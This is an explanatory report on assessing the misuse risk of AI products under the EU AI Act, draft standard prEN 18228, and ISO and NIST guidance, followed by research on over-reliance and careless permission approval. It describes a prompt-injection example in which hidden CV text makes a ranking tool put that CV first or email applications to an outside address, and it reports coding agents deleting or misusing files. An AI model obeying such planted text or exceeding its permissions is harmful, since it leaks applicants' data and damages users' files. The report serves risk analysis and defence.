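# Assessing the misuse risk of AI products over their lifetime, including harm from ordinary authorised use

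## What counts as misuse, and how permitted use can also cause harm

Assessing the misuse risk of an AI product means working out how people might use it in ways its developer did not intend, how likely and how serious the resulting harm would be, and what the developer can do about it. The work begins during design and continues for as long as anyone uses the product. Most of the vocabulary of this work comes from product safety, the body of law and engineering practice that also covers lifts, toys and medical devices.

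The assessment covers more than misuse, because permitted use can also cause harm. For example, someone might ask a chatbot about a medicine, get a wrong answer in a confident tone, act on it and fall ill. Nobody broke a rule or attacked anything, so an assessment limited to rule-breaking would miss the harm.

Suppose a software company sells a supermarket chain a tool that ranks job applicants. A recruiter at the chain uploads a job description and a batch of applications. The tool, which runs on a large language model (the kind of AI behind chatbots), gives each application a score from 0 to 100 with a two-sentence reason, and lists the applicants from highest to lowest. It can also open files in the recruiter's applicant folder and, if the recruiter allows it, send email from the recruiter's account. According to the manual, the ranking is meant to help recruiters decide what to read first,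 and they must read an application before rejecting it.

### Roles and purposes

Article 3 of the European Union's AI Act of 2024 defines providers and deployers. The law firm Osborne Clarke, in *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), sets out the text as legislators amended it in July 2026. A provider, the software company in the example, develops an AI system or has someone else develop it, and puts it on the market under its own name, for money or free. A deployer, here the supermarket chain, is a person or organisation that uses the system under its own authority. People who use AI in a personal, non-professional activity are not deployers. When a teenager talks to a chatbot at home, there is therefore a provider but no deployer, and no employer to give training or notice trouble.

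A product's intended purpose is the use its provider intends, including the specific context and conditions of use. The instructions, technical documentation and sales material are all evidence of it. If a recruitment tool's manual tells recruiters to read every application, but its advertisement shows a recruiter clearing five hundred applications over one cup of coffee, both help determine the tool's intended purpose.

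Article 3 of the Act defines reasonably foreseeable misuse as use that departs from the intended purpose but may result from reasonably foreseeable human behaviour, or from the system's interaction with other systems. It does not mention motive. *AI Risk Management* (CEN-CENELEC, 2026), a draft standard (prEN 18228) from two European standards bodies, repeats this definition almost word for word and adds a note that such misuse "can be intentional or unintentional". The wording could still change, since DIN, the German standards body, was collecting public comments on the draft until 11 November 2026 (DIN, *AI Risk Management*, 2026).

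The note conflicts with how many people understand misuse. They take the word to imply bad intentions, as the Johner Institute, which writes for makers of medical devices, remarks in a guide to the equivalent medical terms. The definitions do not support that reading. A recruiter can misuse the tool by misunderstanding the manual as well as by ignoring it.

### From hazard to residual risk

The remaining terms describe how a product comes to hurt someone. The draft standard, whose definitions iTeh Standards reproduces in *AI Risk Management*, defines a hazard as a potential source of harm. If the ranking tool sometimes misreads a year of parental leave as a dismissal, that tendency is a hazard even when nobody is using the tool. A hazardous situation arises once people are exposed to the hazard, for instance when a recruiter opens a ranking that contains such a mistake about an applicant.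 If the applicant loses an interview because of the mistake, that loss is the harm.

The drafters' definition of harm includes both injury to health and interference with fundamental rights. Interference counts even if the victim suffers no material loss and doesn't know about it. This matters for the ranking tool because rejected applicants rarely find out why they were rejected. Under a definition limited to physical injury and damaged property, the tool would look almost harmless.

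Risk combines the probability of harm with its severity. The probability includes people's exposure to the hazardous situation and their chance of avoiding or limiting the harm. A recruiter who checks the tool's reason against the application therefore lowers the risk, even though the tool still makes the mistake. Residual risk is the risk that remains after safeguards are in place. For example, the company might retrain the model to misread fewer applications and print the relevant passage beside each score. Some errors would still reach recruiters who do not check the passage, and the company has to decide whether it can accept the remaining risk.

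### Four routes to harm

With these terms it is possible to sort the ways in which the ranking tool could do damage.

| Case | With the ranking tool |
|---|---|
| Intended use that still causes harm | A recruiter reads every application, as the manual asks, but believes the tool's false remark that an applicant was dismissed. |
| Straying without ill intent | A recruiter in a hurry rejects everyone who scores below 60 without opening the applications. |
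| Deliberate misuse by an authorised user | A recruiter who wants nobody over fifty tells the tool to mark down long careers. |
| Attack by an outsider | An applicant hides white text in a CV, telling the tool to put that CV first. |

An authorised user is a person the provider or deployer has given access to, so every recruiter in the table is one. The hurried recruiter and the prejudiced recruiter both commit foreseeable misuse as the draft standard defines it. They need different remedies, because a clearer screen or a better manual may help the hurried recruiter but will do nothing about prejudice.

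The applicant with the white text is harder to classify, because they never log in and it is debatable whether they are "using" the tool at all. Security researchers call this trick prompt injection. It works because a language model may treat text inside a document as an instruction from its user. The recruiter uploads the file in good faith, and the tool then acts on the hidden line with the recruiter's permissions. If the recruiter has enabled the tool's email feature, a longer hidden text could make the tool send other people's applications to an outside address, and the logs would show an ordinary session by an authorised user. The assessment could also include the attack by treating it as a hazard or a cause of one, since the draft standard's notes on "hazard" provide for cyber threats being either.

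The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) draws a different distinction, between unauthorised access and unauthorised use, in *Managing Misuse Risk for Dual-Use Foundation Models* (2025), its draft voluntary guidelines for developers of large general-purpose models. Unauthorised access is intrusion by someone without permission to enter the system, such as a thief who copies the model. Unauthorised use is the abuse of legitimate access. NIST's examples are breaking the terms of service and "jailbreaking", which means wording requests so that a model ignores its restrictions. The recruiter who screens out older applicants also falls under unauthorised use.

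The distinction is useful because the two problems need different defences. Stronger access controls keep intruders out, but the prejudiced recruiter already has authorised access, so someone has to notice how that recruiter uses it. The white-text applicant fits neither category well, because the applicant has no account to abuse and has not broken into one, and the recruiter who has an account doesn't know that anything is wrong.

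NIST also uses "misuse" more narrowly than the Europeans do. Its glossary defines misuse risk as the risk that someone will deliberately misuse a model to cause harm, and its scope excludes accidental harm to public safety. NIST acknowledges this limit and refers readers to its other frameworks for the remaining risks. Still, a developer could follow the whole document without considering the hurried recruiter or the applicant with the parental leave.

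### Why harm from intended use belongs in the assessment

Legally, the recruiter who reads everything and believes a false remark has not misused the tool. The European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026) state that foreseeable misuse is by definition use outside the intended purpose. The harm here comes from authorised use, in which a permitted user does what the product allows, with no attack or ill intent.

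Harm from permitted use also belongs in the assessment. The European Commission's *Recital 65*, one of the explanatory paragraphs that precede the AI Act's articles, calls for providers of high-risk systems to look for risks from both the intended purpose and foreseeable misuse. The draft standard also includes both in its definition of who counts as "affected" by an AI system.

Another, practical reason to assess permitted use is that the provider writes the instructions, and so largely decides what counts as intended use. If the manual no longer told recruiters to read applications before rejecting them, the hurried recruiter would arguably be using the tool as intended, yet the same applicants would still lose interviews. If an assessment covered only misuse, a company could narrow its scope by requiring less of users in the instructions.

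Makers of medical devices have long dealt with dangers that come with normal operation. The International Organization for Standardization's guidance on risk management for these devices explains that hazardous situations can arise without any fault, while the device performs as intended (ISO, 2020). A defibrillator is meant to give the patient an electric shock, and a scalpel is meant to be sharp. The comparison with AI is limited, because a surgeon can see that the blade is sharp, whereas the ranking tool's false remark about a dismissal looks exactly like its true ones.

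### Where the idea of foreseeable misuse comes from

The resemblance to medical-device rules comes from product safety. The legal scholar Nathalie Smuha, in *Regulation 2024/1689 of the Eur. Parl. and Council of June 13, 2024*, calls the AI Act "a product safety legislation at heart" because it treats AI systems as products that must meet common European rules before they count as safe. The draft standard prEN 18228 also builds on established product-safety practice, and takes its definitions of hazard, risk and residual risk from a 2014 ISO guide.

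The AI Act's definition of foreseeable misuse closely resembles the one in ISO 14971, the international standard on risk management for medical devices. The standard's third edition, ISO's *Medical devices — Application of risk management to medical devices* (2019), introduced a definition of the term, which covers use that the manufacturer did not intend but that can result from "readily predictable human behaviour". Recital 65 of the Act uses the same phrase, and the AI draft has an identical note about intentional and unintentional misuse. The Act adds a clause on interaction with other systems. For example, a supermarket might connect the ranking tool to another company's software that sends a rejection letter to everybody in the lower half of the list. This could cause harm without any predictable behaviour by a recruiter.

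ISO's guidance on medical devices also shows why a warning may not be enough to prevent misuse. In its example, the manufacturer of a single-use device expected some people to reuse it, so it printed warnings and tested them on users. The users understood the correct use and the danger, but the test showed that some were still likely to reuse the device. The manufacturer therefore kept reuse in the risk analysis and might need safeguards beyond labels and instructions. The manual's line about reading every application is the same type of warning.

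It is less settled how much misuse a manufacturer must foresee. The Johner Institute says a manufacturer should expect a patient to share a single-use lancet with relatives, but could not reasonably have expected a surgeon to use a disposable general-surgery scalpel for experimental surgery on nerves. The Institute sees no sharp line between the two cases, only degrees of probability. It does suggest one firm rule, that anything that has happened once should count as foreseeable from then on. It also warns against treating a misuse as unforeseeable just because the manufacturer failed to foresee it. On this view, the set of foreseeable misuses grows as people use the product, so an assessment that was complete at release will become incomplete.

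### Products with no fixed purpose

Misuse is easiest to define when a product's purpose is narrow. ISO lists what a statement of intended use for a medical device typically contains: the medical indication, the patients, the part of the body, the type of user, the place of use and the operating principle. Any use outside those limits may be misuse. The ranking tool's intended use is nearly as easy to define. The law firm Skadden's *AI Act Update* (2026) notes that employment decisions are also on the Act's list of high-risk purposes, so the tool's provider can expect the heavier duties.

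The maker of a general-purpose chatbot offers it for writing, coding, advice, companionship and whatever else people think of. Since misuse means use outside the intended purpose, very little counts as misuse of such a chatbot apart from what the provider expressly forbids. NIST also puts the general-purpose nature of these models first on its list of difficulties, because people apply them in fields the developer never considered, and the developer then struggles to anticipate, measure or monitor misuse.

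In draft guidelines published for comment in May 2026, which will not bind the courts, the Commission tries to stop providers from benefiting from vague descriptions of their systems. If a provider presents its system as broadly applicable and does not consistently exclude high-risk uses, the Commission will treat those uses as part of the intended purpose. The standards specialist Adam Leon Smith (2026) summarised this in a headline, *A general intended purpose includes all high risk use cases by default*. Excluding a use in the terms of service does not help a provider whose examples or marketing promote it.

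A provider can still limit a product's intended purpose if the product keeps to that limit. *Guidelines on High Risk Ai systems* (2026), from the democracy-support network EPD, cites the draft's example of a chatbot that stays out of the high-risk class for systems that influence elections because it clearly replies that it cannot give voting advice. The law firm DLA Piper (2026) argues instead that the user of a multi-purpose tool such as ChatGPT defines its intended purpose by choosing the specific use. That describes how people work with such tools, but it is hard to reconcile with Article 3, which ties the purpose to what the provider intends and publishes.

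The dispute matters to the supermarket chain if it drops the ranking tool and has its recruiters paste applications into an ordinary chatbot instead. If the chatbot's maker has not credibly excluded hiring, hiring is part of the intended purpose, and any harm from a bad ranking comes from authorised use. If the maker has excluded it credibly, the recruiters are misusing the product. The chain may then also take on a provider's legal duties for a system it did not build, because it has given the chatbot a new, high-risk purpose.

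## What laws, standards and guidance ask of developers

The EU's AI Act contains the most detailed binding rules on the misuse of AI products. Its main duties apply to providers of high-risk systems. These include AI with a safety role in regulated products such as medical devices (Annex I) and AI for sensitive purposes such as hiring (Annex III). The supermarket's ranking tool comes under Annex III.

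The other main frameworks are voluntary. Two European standards bodies are drafting prEN 18228 to help providers comply with the Act. ISO/IEC 42005 explains how to assess an AI system's effects on people. In the United States, NIST has published a general AI Risk Management Framework and draft guidelines on deliberate misuse (AI 800-1). Companies that build the most capable general-purpose models can sign the EU's Code of Practice.

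| Framework | What it covers | Whom it binds | What it leaves out |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI Act, Articles 9 and 72 | Risks to health, safety and fundamental rights, from intended use and foreseeable misuse | Providers of high-risk systems, from December 2027 or August 2028 | Products outside the high-risk class |
| AI Act, new bans in Article 5 | Sexual images of real people without their consent; child sexual abuse material | Providers and deployers of any AI system, since 2 December 2026 | Other kinds of misuse |
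| prEN 18228 (draft) | A process for managing the same risks as Article 9 | Nobody | Levels of acceptable risk |
| ISO/IEC 42005:2025 | Effects of an AI system on individuals and society | Nobody | Fixed criteria for an acceptable effect |
| NIST AI Risk Management Framework | AI risks of every kind | Nobody | Levels of acceptable risk |
| NIST AI 800-1 (draft) | Deliberate misuse of large general-purpose models | Nobody | Accidental harm |
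| Code of Practice, safety chapter | Large-scale risks from the most capable models | Companies that sign it | Harm that stays small in scale |

### Article 9: managing risks

Article 9 requires the provider of a high-risk system to manage the system's risks continuously throughout its life. The provider must first identify the known and foreseeable risks that intended use poses to health, safety and fundamental rights. It must then estimate and evaluate the risks that may emerge from intended use and foreseeable misuse, evaluate any further risks revealed by monitoring after release, and adopt measures to address the risks it has found.

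For the ranking tool, the company would start with the risk that recruiters who follow the manual still believe a false remark about an applicant. When estimating the risks, it would also consider the hurried recruiter who rejects everyone scoring below 60. If the company later learns through monitoring that another customer uses the scores to decide whom to dismiss, it has to evaluate that use too.

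The article mentions foreseeable misuse at the estimating step but not at the identifying step. The duty to identify risks should still be read as covering misuse, because a provider cannot estimate a risk it has not identified. Recital 65 supports this reading, since it calls on providers to look for risks from both intended use and foreseeable misuse.

Article 9 also ranks safeguards in order of preference. The provider must first remove or reduce risks through design, as far as this is technically feasible. For risks it cannot eliminate, it must add controls where appropriate. It must also give deployers information and, where appropriate, training. A company that knew its tool misread parental leave could not just warn recruiters in the manual if retraining the model would fix the problem. The provider must also test the product before release against measures and thresholds it set in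 advance, and consider whether it is likely to harm children or other vulnerable groups.

The provider must then judge the residual risk acceptable, but the Act sets no numerical threshold. Article 9 covers only risks that the provider can reasonably reduce through design, development or technical information. The software company could make the tool refuse instructions to mark down long careers, but it has no duty under this article to change a supermarket's attitude to older workers.

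The July 2026 amendments, in the European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), left Article 9 unchanged. However, they let the Commission limit specific duties under Article 9 and several other articles for Annex I products where existing product law already protects people equally well. The Commission has until 2 August 2027 to specify which systems and duties this affects. This does not apply to the ranking tool, which comes under Annex III.

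### Article 72: monitoring after release

The consolidated text in the AI Act Service Desk's *Article 72* requires providers to "actively and systematically" collect and analyse data on how a high-risk system performs throughout its lifetime, so waiting for complaints would not be enough. The data can come from deployers or other sources. Where relevant, providers must also analyse how the system interacts with other AI systems, such as the software that turns the tool's rankings into rejection letters.

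Providers monitor the system to check that it still meets the Act's requirements for high-risk systems. Misuse is relevant indirectly, because one of those requirements, Article 9, obliges providers to evaluate new risks found in the monitoring data. If the company learns that most recruiters never open the applications of low-scoring candidates, it has to revisit its estimate of the hurried recruiter and perhaps redesign the screen.

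Much of this depends on the supermarket chain, because the company may be unable to see what recruiters do after they read a score. Article 26 requires deployers to monitor the system according to its instructions and, where relevant, to inform the provider.

The provider must write a monitoring plan and include it in the product's technical documentation. The original Act required the Commission to issue a binding template for these plans by February 2026. The European Parliament and Council removed that power in July 2026, arguing that providers needed flexibility to fit monitoring to their own organisations. The Commission must instead publish guidance with a voluntary template by 2 September 2027, three months before the high-risk rules start to apply to the ranking tool. Providers of Annex I products that already have a monitoring plan under other EU product law can add the AI elements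 to it, as long as the result protects people equally well.

### When the duties begin

Under the original Act, the high-risk duties would have started on 2 August 2026 for Annex III systems and a year later for Annex I systems. The amended dates are 2 December 2027 and 2 August 2028. The postponement covers only Sections 1 to 3 of Chapter III, which contain the rules on which systems are high-risk and most of the duties, including Article 9. Article 72 and Article 73, on reporting serious incidents, are in Chapter IX. The Act's general starting date for provisions without their own date is 2 August 2026.

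Digital Policy Alert's *Performance monitoring requirement for "high-risk AI systems"* lists Articles 72 and 73 as applicable since 2 August 2026 to providers of many Annex I systems, and describes the amendments as bringing these duties forward. This is formally correct, because the original text delayed Annex I classification and all "corresponding obligations" until August 2027, whereas the amended text delays only three sections of Chapter III.

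In practice, no provider has to comply with Article 72 yet. It binds providers of high-risk systems, and Article 6, which determines which systems are high-risk, has been postponed. The European Commission's *AI Omnibus Q&A session* (2025), a set of slides for EU governments, explains that no system counts as high-risk until Article 6 applies. Duties elsewhere in the Act may formally apply before then, but they have no practical effect because nobody is subject to them.

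The slides describe the proposal rather than the final law, and their example is Article 86, on the right to an explanation. But the final law postpones the same three sections, so the reasoning should also hold for Articles 72 and 73. The new arrangement for machinery supports the same reading. The European Parliament and Council moved AI in machinery under separate rules, which must reflect Articles 72 and 73 and apply by 2 August 2028. They said they chose that date to stay aligned with the start of the high-risk rules. That reason would be odd if they had thought monitoring was already compulsory for similar products. A court could still disagree, since only the Court of Justice of the EU can interpret the Act authoritatively.

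A high-risk system that is already on the market when the rules start comes under them only if its design later changes significantly. The relevant date is when the provider sold the first unit of that type and model. If the software company launches the ranking tool in November 2027, it can keep selling the same version to new supermarkets for years without having to meet the duties in Articles 9 and 72. Systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030, even if their design has not changed.

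### A duty that already applies

Article 5 of the Act already requires providers to plan for foreseeable misuse, even if their product is not high-risk. Since 2 December 2026, it has prohibited AI systems that produce realistic sexual images of identifiable people without their consent, or child sexual abuse material. The ban covers apps built to undress people in photographs. It can also cover an ordinary image generator if such images are a foreseeable and reproducible result and the provider lacks adequate safeguards.

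Those safeguards must account for foreseeable misuse, including attempts to get round them, and the provider must correct misuse that it observes or that others report. The European Parliament and Council give examples such as cleaning the training data, training the model to refuse, filtering its output and detecting abuse. Which safeguards are reasonable depends on the product and how the provider distributes it, since a company that runs its generator on a website can track misuse more easily than one that has released the model for anyone to download. A deployer, by contrast, breaks the ban only if it uses a system in order to make such material, so accidental generation is not a breach.

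### Disclaimers and broadly marketed products

Under the European Commission's draft guidelines, a disclaimer alone does not keep a broadly marketed product out of the high-risk class. The draft is less clear about foreseeable uses. It would treat high-risk uses as part of a broad product's purpose, especially where they are feasible and reasonably foreseeable, but it also defines foreseeable misuse as outside the intended purpose. These positions are compatible if one first looks at how the provider presents the product. If a company advertises an assistant for "any office task", its intended purpose includes ranking job applicants, because that is a foreseeable office task. If a company sells a tool for writing restaurant menus and describes it that way everywhere, a restaurant manager who uses it to rank job applicants is misusing it. The tool stays outside the high-risk class even if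 the company could have predicted this misuse.

Article 9 applies only to high-risk systems, so the menu company has no duty under it to assess the hiring misuse, however predictable. The restaurant may become the provider of a high-risk system by giving the tool a new purpose, and would then have to assess the risks itself. The menu company would normally have to help by sharing documentation and known weaknesses, but amended Article 25 releases it from this duty if it has clearly specified that customers must not turn the tool into a high-risk system. The restaurant can then be required to assess the risks without the information it needs.

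The Commission has not yet finalised the guidelines. According to the newsletter EU AI Regulation Decoded (2026), officials took comments until 23 July 2026 and planned to adopt the final version by the end of the year. Latvia's central bank, Latvijas Banka, still describes them as a draft in its guide to the amended rules.

### The draft European standard

prEN 18228 turns the general duties of Article 9 into a working procedure. As the abstract in StandICT.eu's *prEN 18228 AI Risk Management* describes it, the provider identifies hazards, estimates and evaluates the risks, controls them, and monitors whether the controls work. This continues throughout the system's life cycle. The procedure covers risks to health, safety and fundamental rights. It is not meant for risks that an organisation itself faces, such as lawsuits or lost sales.

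According to the scope statement published by the German standards body DIN, the draft requires the provider to set objective criteria for acceptable risk but does not specify acceptable levels. The software company would therefore have to decide in advance how many qualified applicants the tool may rank too low. Two companies could follow the standard correctly and set very different limits. Writing the criteria down at least lets an outsider question them and makes it harder for a company to relax them after a disappointing test.

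If the EU publishes a reference to a finished standard in its Official Journal, the standard becomes harmonised, and authorities presume that a provider who follows it meets the corresponding requirements. Providers can still comply by other means. European Parliament Research's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline updated in October 2026, reports that the standards bodies missed deadlines in April and August 2025. By October 2026 they had published one harmonised standard under the Act, on quality management, and the others were still in development.

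prEN 18228 is one of the unfinished ones. It went out for formal comment on 7 May 2026, and iTeh Standards list 30 March 2027 as its publication date. To save time, CEN and CENELEC (2025) decided that AI Act standards can skip the final vote if the result of this comment stage is positive. They would then deal with the comments in the next version. If prEN 18228 takes that route, its first edition could contain weaknesses that reviewers have already pointed out.

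### Voluntary guidance from ISO and NIST

ISO/IEC 42005, published in 2025, is guidance for organisations that develop, provide or use AI. It describes how to carry out and record an impact assessment, a study of how an AI system could affect individuals, groups and society. The record has separate entries for intended and unintended uses. It also lists foreseeable misuse, alongside system failures, as a possible source of harm.

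Keeping these entries separate is useful because an unintended use may be harmless or even welcome. A recruiter who notices that good applicants keep scoring low might use the ranking tool to find a badly written job advertisement. The company never planned for this use but has no reason to prevent it. Rejecting everyone who scores below 60 would belong in both entries, with an account of who would be harmed and how.

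NIST's AI Risk Management Framework, published in January 2023, organises AI risk management into four functions. "Govern" covers policies and responsibilities, "map" covers the product's context and possible effects, "measure" covers testing and tracking, and "manage" covers decisions about which risks to treat and how. The framework recommends plans for monitoring a product after release, including ways to collect user feedback and respond to incidents. It leaves each organisation to decide how much risk it will tolerate.

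Harm from authorised use fits easily into this framework. NIST's July 2024 companion document on generative AI lists over-reliance and emotional entanglement among the risks of human-AI interaction. A developer worried about users believing wrong answers will therefore find more help here than in AI 800-1, NIST's guidelines specifically on misuse.

The second draft of AI 800-1, from January 2025, sets seven objectives for developers of large general-purpose models:

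1. Anticipate how people could misuse the model.
2. Make plans for managing that risk.
3. Manage the risk that someone steals the model.
4. Measure the risk of misuse.
5. Make sure the risk is under control before releasing the model.
6. Collect information about misuse after release and respond to it.
7. Be appropriately open about the risk.

Theft has its own objective because a thief with a copy of the model can remove its safeguards and use it where the developer cannot monitor it. The sixth objective resembles Article 72 but covers only deliberate misuse, since NIST explicitly excludes accidental harm from AI 800-1.

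### The Code of Practice for general-purpose models

The AI Act has separate rules for general-purpose models, on which other companies build products like the ranking tool. Makers of the most capable models must assess and reduce "systemic" risks, which could spread widely and do serious damage across the EU. They can show that they do so by following the Code of Practice, published in July 2025. Under its safety chapter, they identify and analyse these risks, decide in advance how much risk they will accept, test the model, protect it from theft and keep monitoring it after release. They must always consider four risks: help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons, help with cyberattacks, loss of human control over the model, and harmful manipulation of people.

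*Risk responsibility allocation in the EU GPAI Code of Practice* (2026), a report from the Commission's digital department, DG CNECT, explains that signatories to the Code must also assign four roles within the company: overseeing risks, owning them, supporting and monitoring that work, and providing assurance that it is adequate. They must give the people in these roles enough staff, money, information and computing power. Separating the roles makes it less likely that the manager who wants to release a model is the only person who judges whether it is safe.

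Signing the Code is voluntary, but the underlying duties are law. European Parliament Research points out that following the Code does not create a presumption of compliance, whereas following a harmonised standard would. The Code addresses models and large-scale harm. It would cover a model that manipulates people on a wide scale, but if one recruiter believes a false remark, that is a matter for the maker of the ranking tool.

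### Misuse that unfolds over time

*Regulating AI Agents* (March 2026) argues that periodic evaluation misses misuse that unfolds over time. Agents are AI systems that carry out tasks in many steps, using tools such as files and email. Suppose a recruiter asks the ranking tool in March to list applicants' graduation years, in April to sort the applicants by year, and in May to email rejections to everyone at the bottom. Together the requests screen out older applicants, but each one looks like ordinary office work, so a test that examines them one at a time would probably find nothing wrong.

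The objection is strongest against frameworks that rely on testing before release. Article 72 meets part of it, since providers will have to monitor high-risk systems throughout their lifetime and consider how they interact with other AI systems. Article 12 also requires these systems to record events automatically, partly to support the monitoring. But neither article requires providers to connect separate requests into a pattern, so whether anyone does will depend on the provider's monitoring plan. Providers and deployers also need only keep the records for six months. If the recruiter spread the same steps over a year, the record of the first request could be deleted before the last request made its purpose clear.

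## How users come to rely on wrong outputs and careless permissions

A recruiter who follows the ranking tool's manual exactly can still believe a false remark in its output about an applicant. Researchers call this over-reliance, which means accepting an AI output that one should have checked or rejected. It happens to competent people in work they know well. Doctors have abandoned correct answers because of an AI system's advice, and programmers who carefully read an agent's code often approve its commands while barely reading them.

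### Errors that look right

A language model writes false sentences in the same assured style as true ones, so the wording gives the reader little warning. Wharton Executive Education's *Thinking Fast, Slow, Artificially* (2026) summarises experiments by Steven Shaw and Gideon Nave of the Wharton School on how people handle such errors. Participants solved puzzles whose obvious answer tends to be wrong. Some worked alone, while others could consult a chatbot set up to give either the correct answer or a confident wrong one. Compared with the group working alone, people with the chatbot were 25 percentage points more accurate when its answer was correct and 15 points less accurate when it was wrong. They also felt surer of their answers, although the chatbot was wrong about half the time. Across three experiments with 1,372 participants, people accepted faulty answers 73.2% of the time, according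 to Slashdot's *'Cognitive Surrender' Leads AI Users To Abandon Logical Thinking, Research Finds*. The psychology news site PsyPost reports that a 20-cent bonus and immediate feedback raised the rejection of faulty advice from 20% to 42%.

Feedback alone can make people much less likely to rely on wrong outputs. *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (Jones, Wong and colleagues, 2026) describes an experiment in which people answered questions about physics, probability and logic, then discussed five of them with a chatbot. Depending on the group, the chatbot argued for the right answer always, half the time or never. When participants learned the correct answer after each conversation, they came to follow the always-right chatbot 67% of the time and the always-wrong one 21%. Without that feedback, the always-wrong chatbot persuaded participants 48% of the time,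 with no reliable difference from the always-right one. The questions were so hard that a test group scored about as well as by guessing, so participants had little knowledge to help them resist a wrong argument.

Recruiters also get little feedback. They do not find out which rejected applicants would have been good at the job, so the ranking tool could be wrong for months without anyone noticing.

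Professional knowledge helps users catch wrong outputs, but not always enough. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* describes a 2025 randomised trial of 44 doctors in Pakistan who had all taken a 20-hour course on using AI. They diagnosed six written cases and could consult recommendations from ChatGPT-4o. For half the doctors, the researchers had put errors into three of the six recommendations. Those doctors scored 73.3% on diagnostic reasoning, compared with 84.9% for the doctors whose recommendations had no planted errors. Because the researchers set the error rate, the trial measures how doctors respond to errors rather than how much harm ChatGPT-4o causes.

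Developers often link answers to sources so that users have something to check. Chanda, Wies and colleagues (2026), in *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance*, tested this on 46 dermatology doctors from 21 countries. Each doctor answered 16 questions alone, then saw the answer and sources of an assistant running on Llama-4 Scout, judged whether the sources supported the answer, and could change their own answer. In cases where the doctor had been right and the assistant was wrong, doctors kept their answer 23 of 25 times when they saw no support in the sources, but only 8 of 23 times when they thought a source supported the assistant. The numbers are small, and a doctor who already found the assistant's answer convincing may have read the sources more generously. Still, a real source cited for a wrong answer can evidently make the error harder to reject.

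### Invented citations in court

Courts have produced the largest public record of people relying on false AI output at work. Researcher Damien Charlotin keeps a database of court decisions that deal with AI-invented material, usually citations to nonexistent cases. It held an estimated 712 decisions in late December 2025, according to Bloomberg Government's *AI-Faked Cases Become Core Issue Irritating Overworked Judges* (2025). By 10 October 2026 it held 2,184, including 1,492 from the United States.

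The legal-data company Vaquill counted the American entries that involve lawyers and found 4 from 2023, 14 from 2024, 207 from 2025 and 361 from 2026 up to October. Another 885 American entries involve people representing themselves. Some errors have got past several professionals. In May 2026, Georgia's Supreme Court threw out a trial court's order in a case where Charlotin lists both the prosecutor and the judge as users of AI.

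The database cannot be used to calculate an error rate, because nobody knows how many lawyers used AI without making a mistake or made one that no judge noticed. Part of the growth may come from wider use of AI and more suspicious judges. The problem also affects specialist products. UNC Law Library's *Handling Hallucinations* (2026) cites a 2025 article by Magesh and colleagues, who found that legal research tools that retrieve real documents still produced false material at rates of 17% to 33%.

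### The cost of checking

A lawyer can look up a citation in a minute or two. A recruiter who checks the ranking tool's reason for a low score spends about as long as it would take to read the application, and so loses the time the tool was supposed to save. *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness*, a review of AI in medical education, reports that people defer to AI more as its output becomes harder to verify.

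Users can also misjudge whether AI tools save them time overall. METR, an independent organisation that evaluates AI, found that AI tools made experienced open-source programmers about 20% slower in the first half of 2025 (METR, 2026). *From Delegation to Action Approval* (Wu, Wermke and colleagues, 2026) notes in its review of earlier research that the programmers believed the tools had sped them up. The paper also cites a study in which programmers using the code-suggestion tool Copilot spent about a fifth of their time verifying its suggestions.

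The slowdown is not evidence about current tools. The blogger Dubach reports that in METR's follow-up, programmers who had taken part before finished tasks an estimated 18% faster with AI, and new recruits 4% faster. Both estimates were uncertain enough to include a slowdown. METR considers the new data unreliable because many programmers refused to join a study that would make them work without AI. The earlier experiment is still useful for showing how badly people judged their own speed.

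Users can spend time checking an output and still miss the error. *Looks Fine to Me* (2026) describes an experiment in which 36 people completed programming tasks with an agent whose work was sometimes correct, sometimes visibly broken and sometimes wrong in hidden ways. Participants who missed the hidden defects were often highly confident. Some ran general checks that could not have exposed the defect, and others saw evidence of it but misread it.

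Better displays may not stop users from relying on wrong outputs. In *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (2026), a new screen that listed an agent's assumptions helped people find errors faster and made them more confident, but did not meaningfully improve their final accuracy. Experts miss errors too. In a test described in *EduPanel* (2026), researchers planted wrong ratings in an AI system's assessments of teaching videos. Experts caught 44% of the planted errors and wrongly objected to 10% of the correct ratings. They noticed 55% of the largest errors but only 29% of the smallest.

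### Attention that fades

People may also look less closely once a tool has usually been right. In an experiment reviewed in *Augmentation or erosion?*, Dratsch and colleagues asked 27 radiologists to read 50 mammograms with suggestions that supposedly came from a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were correct, to build trust, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong. Inexperienced radiologists' accuracy fell from 79.7% with correct suggestions to 19.8% with wrong ones, and very experienced radiologists' accuracy fell from 82.3% to 45.5%. However, every radiologist saw the ten correct suggestions first, so the experiment cannot separate the effect of that early run from a general tendency to follow advice.

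Permission requests show more clearly how attention fades over time. Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, can ask users before running a command or changing a file. Users approve 97% of these requests, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code*. Most requests are probably harmless, so that figure alone does not prove carelessness. In a test with dangerous commands, relayed by the website Hyrax, people stopped 143 of 1,053 (13.6%). They stopped about 17% early in a session but about 5% after 50 or more requests. An automatic checker stopped 89% of the same commands. Anthropic had an interest in the outcome because it used its safety data to justify making automatic checking the default for many customers.

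In August and September 2026, Wu and colleagues surveyed 203 programmers who use coding agents and found a similar weakness, without relying on a vendor's data. Of those who carefully reviewed most or all of the agent's code, 61% still often approved at least one type of action without close review. Such approvals were more common among programmers who knew of security or privacy incidents. Knowing about the danger did not seem to make people careful, though heavy users may both hear of more incidents and approve more requests. The programmers described their own habits and were not a representative sample.

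*Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), a study of how software practitioners make permission decisions, suggests that repeated approval may come from habit, fatigue or the need to keep working, so a provider could easily misread these approvals as a sign of trust. Some users turn the requests off. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes a setting that does this, with the words "dangerously skip permissions" in its name.

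### Agents that do damage within their permissions

Careless approval matters more for agents than for chatbots, because a user can ignore a bad sentence but may be unable to recover a deleted file. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (Zhong, Liao and colleagues, 2026) analysed 290 public reports of coding agents misusing files between February 2024 and March 2026. The reports covered 13 products, including Claude Code, OpenAI's Codex and Cursor. Actual harm or a demonstrated attack was described in 207 of the reports, and the rest described weaknesses.

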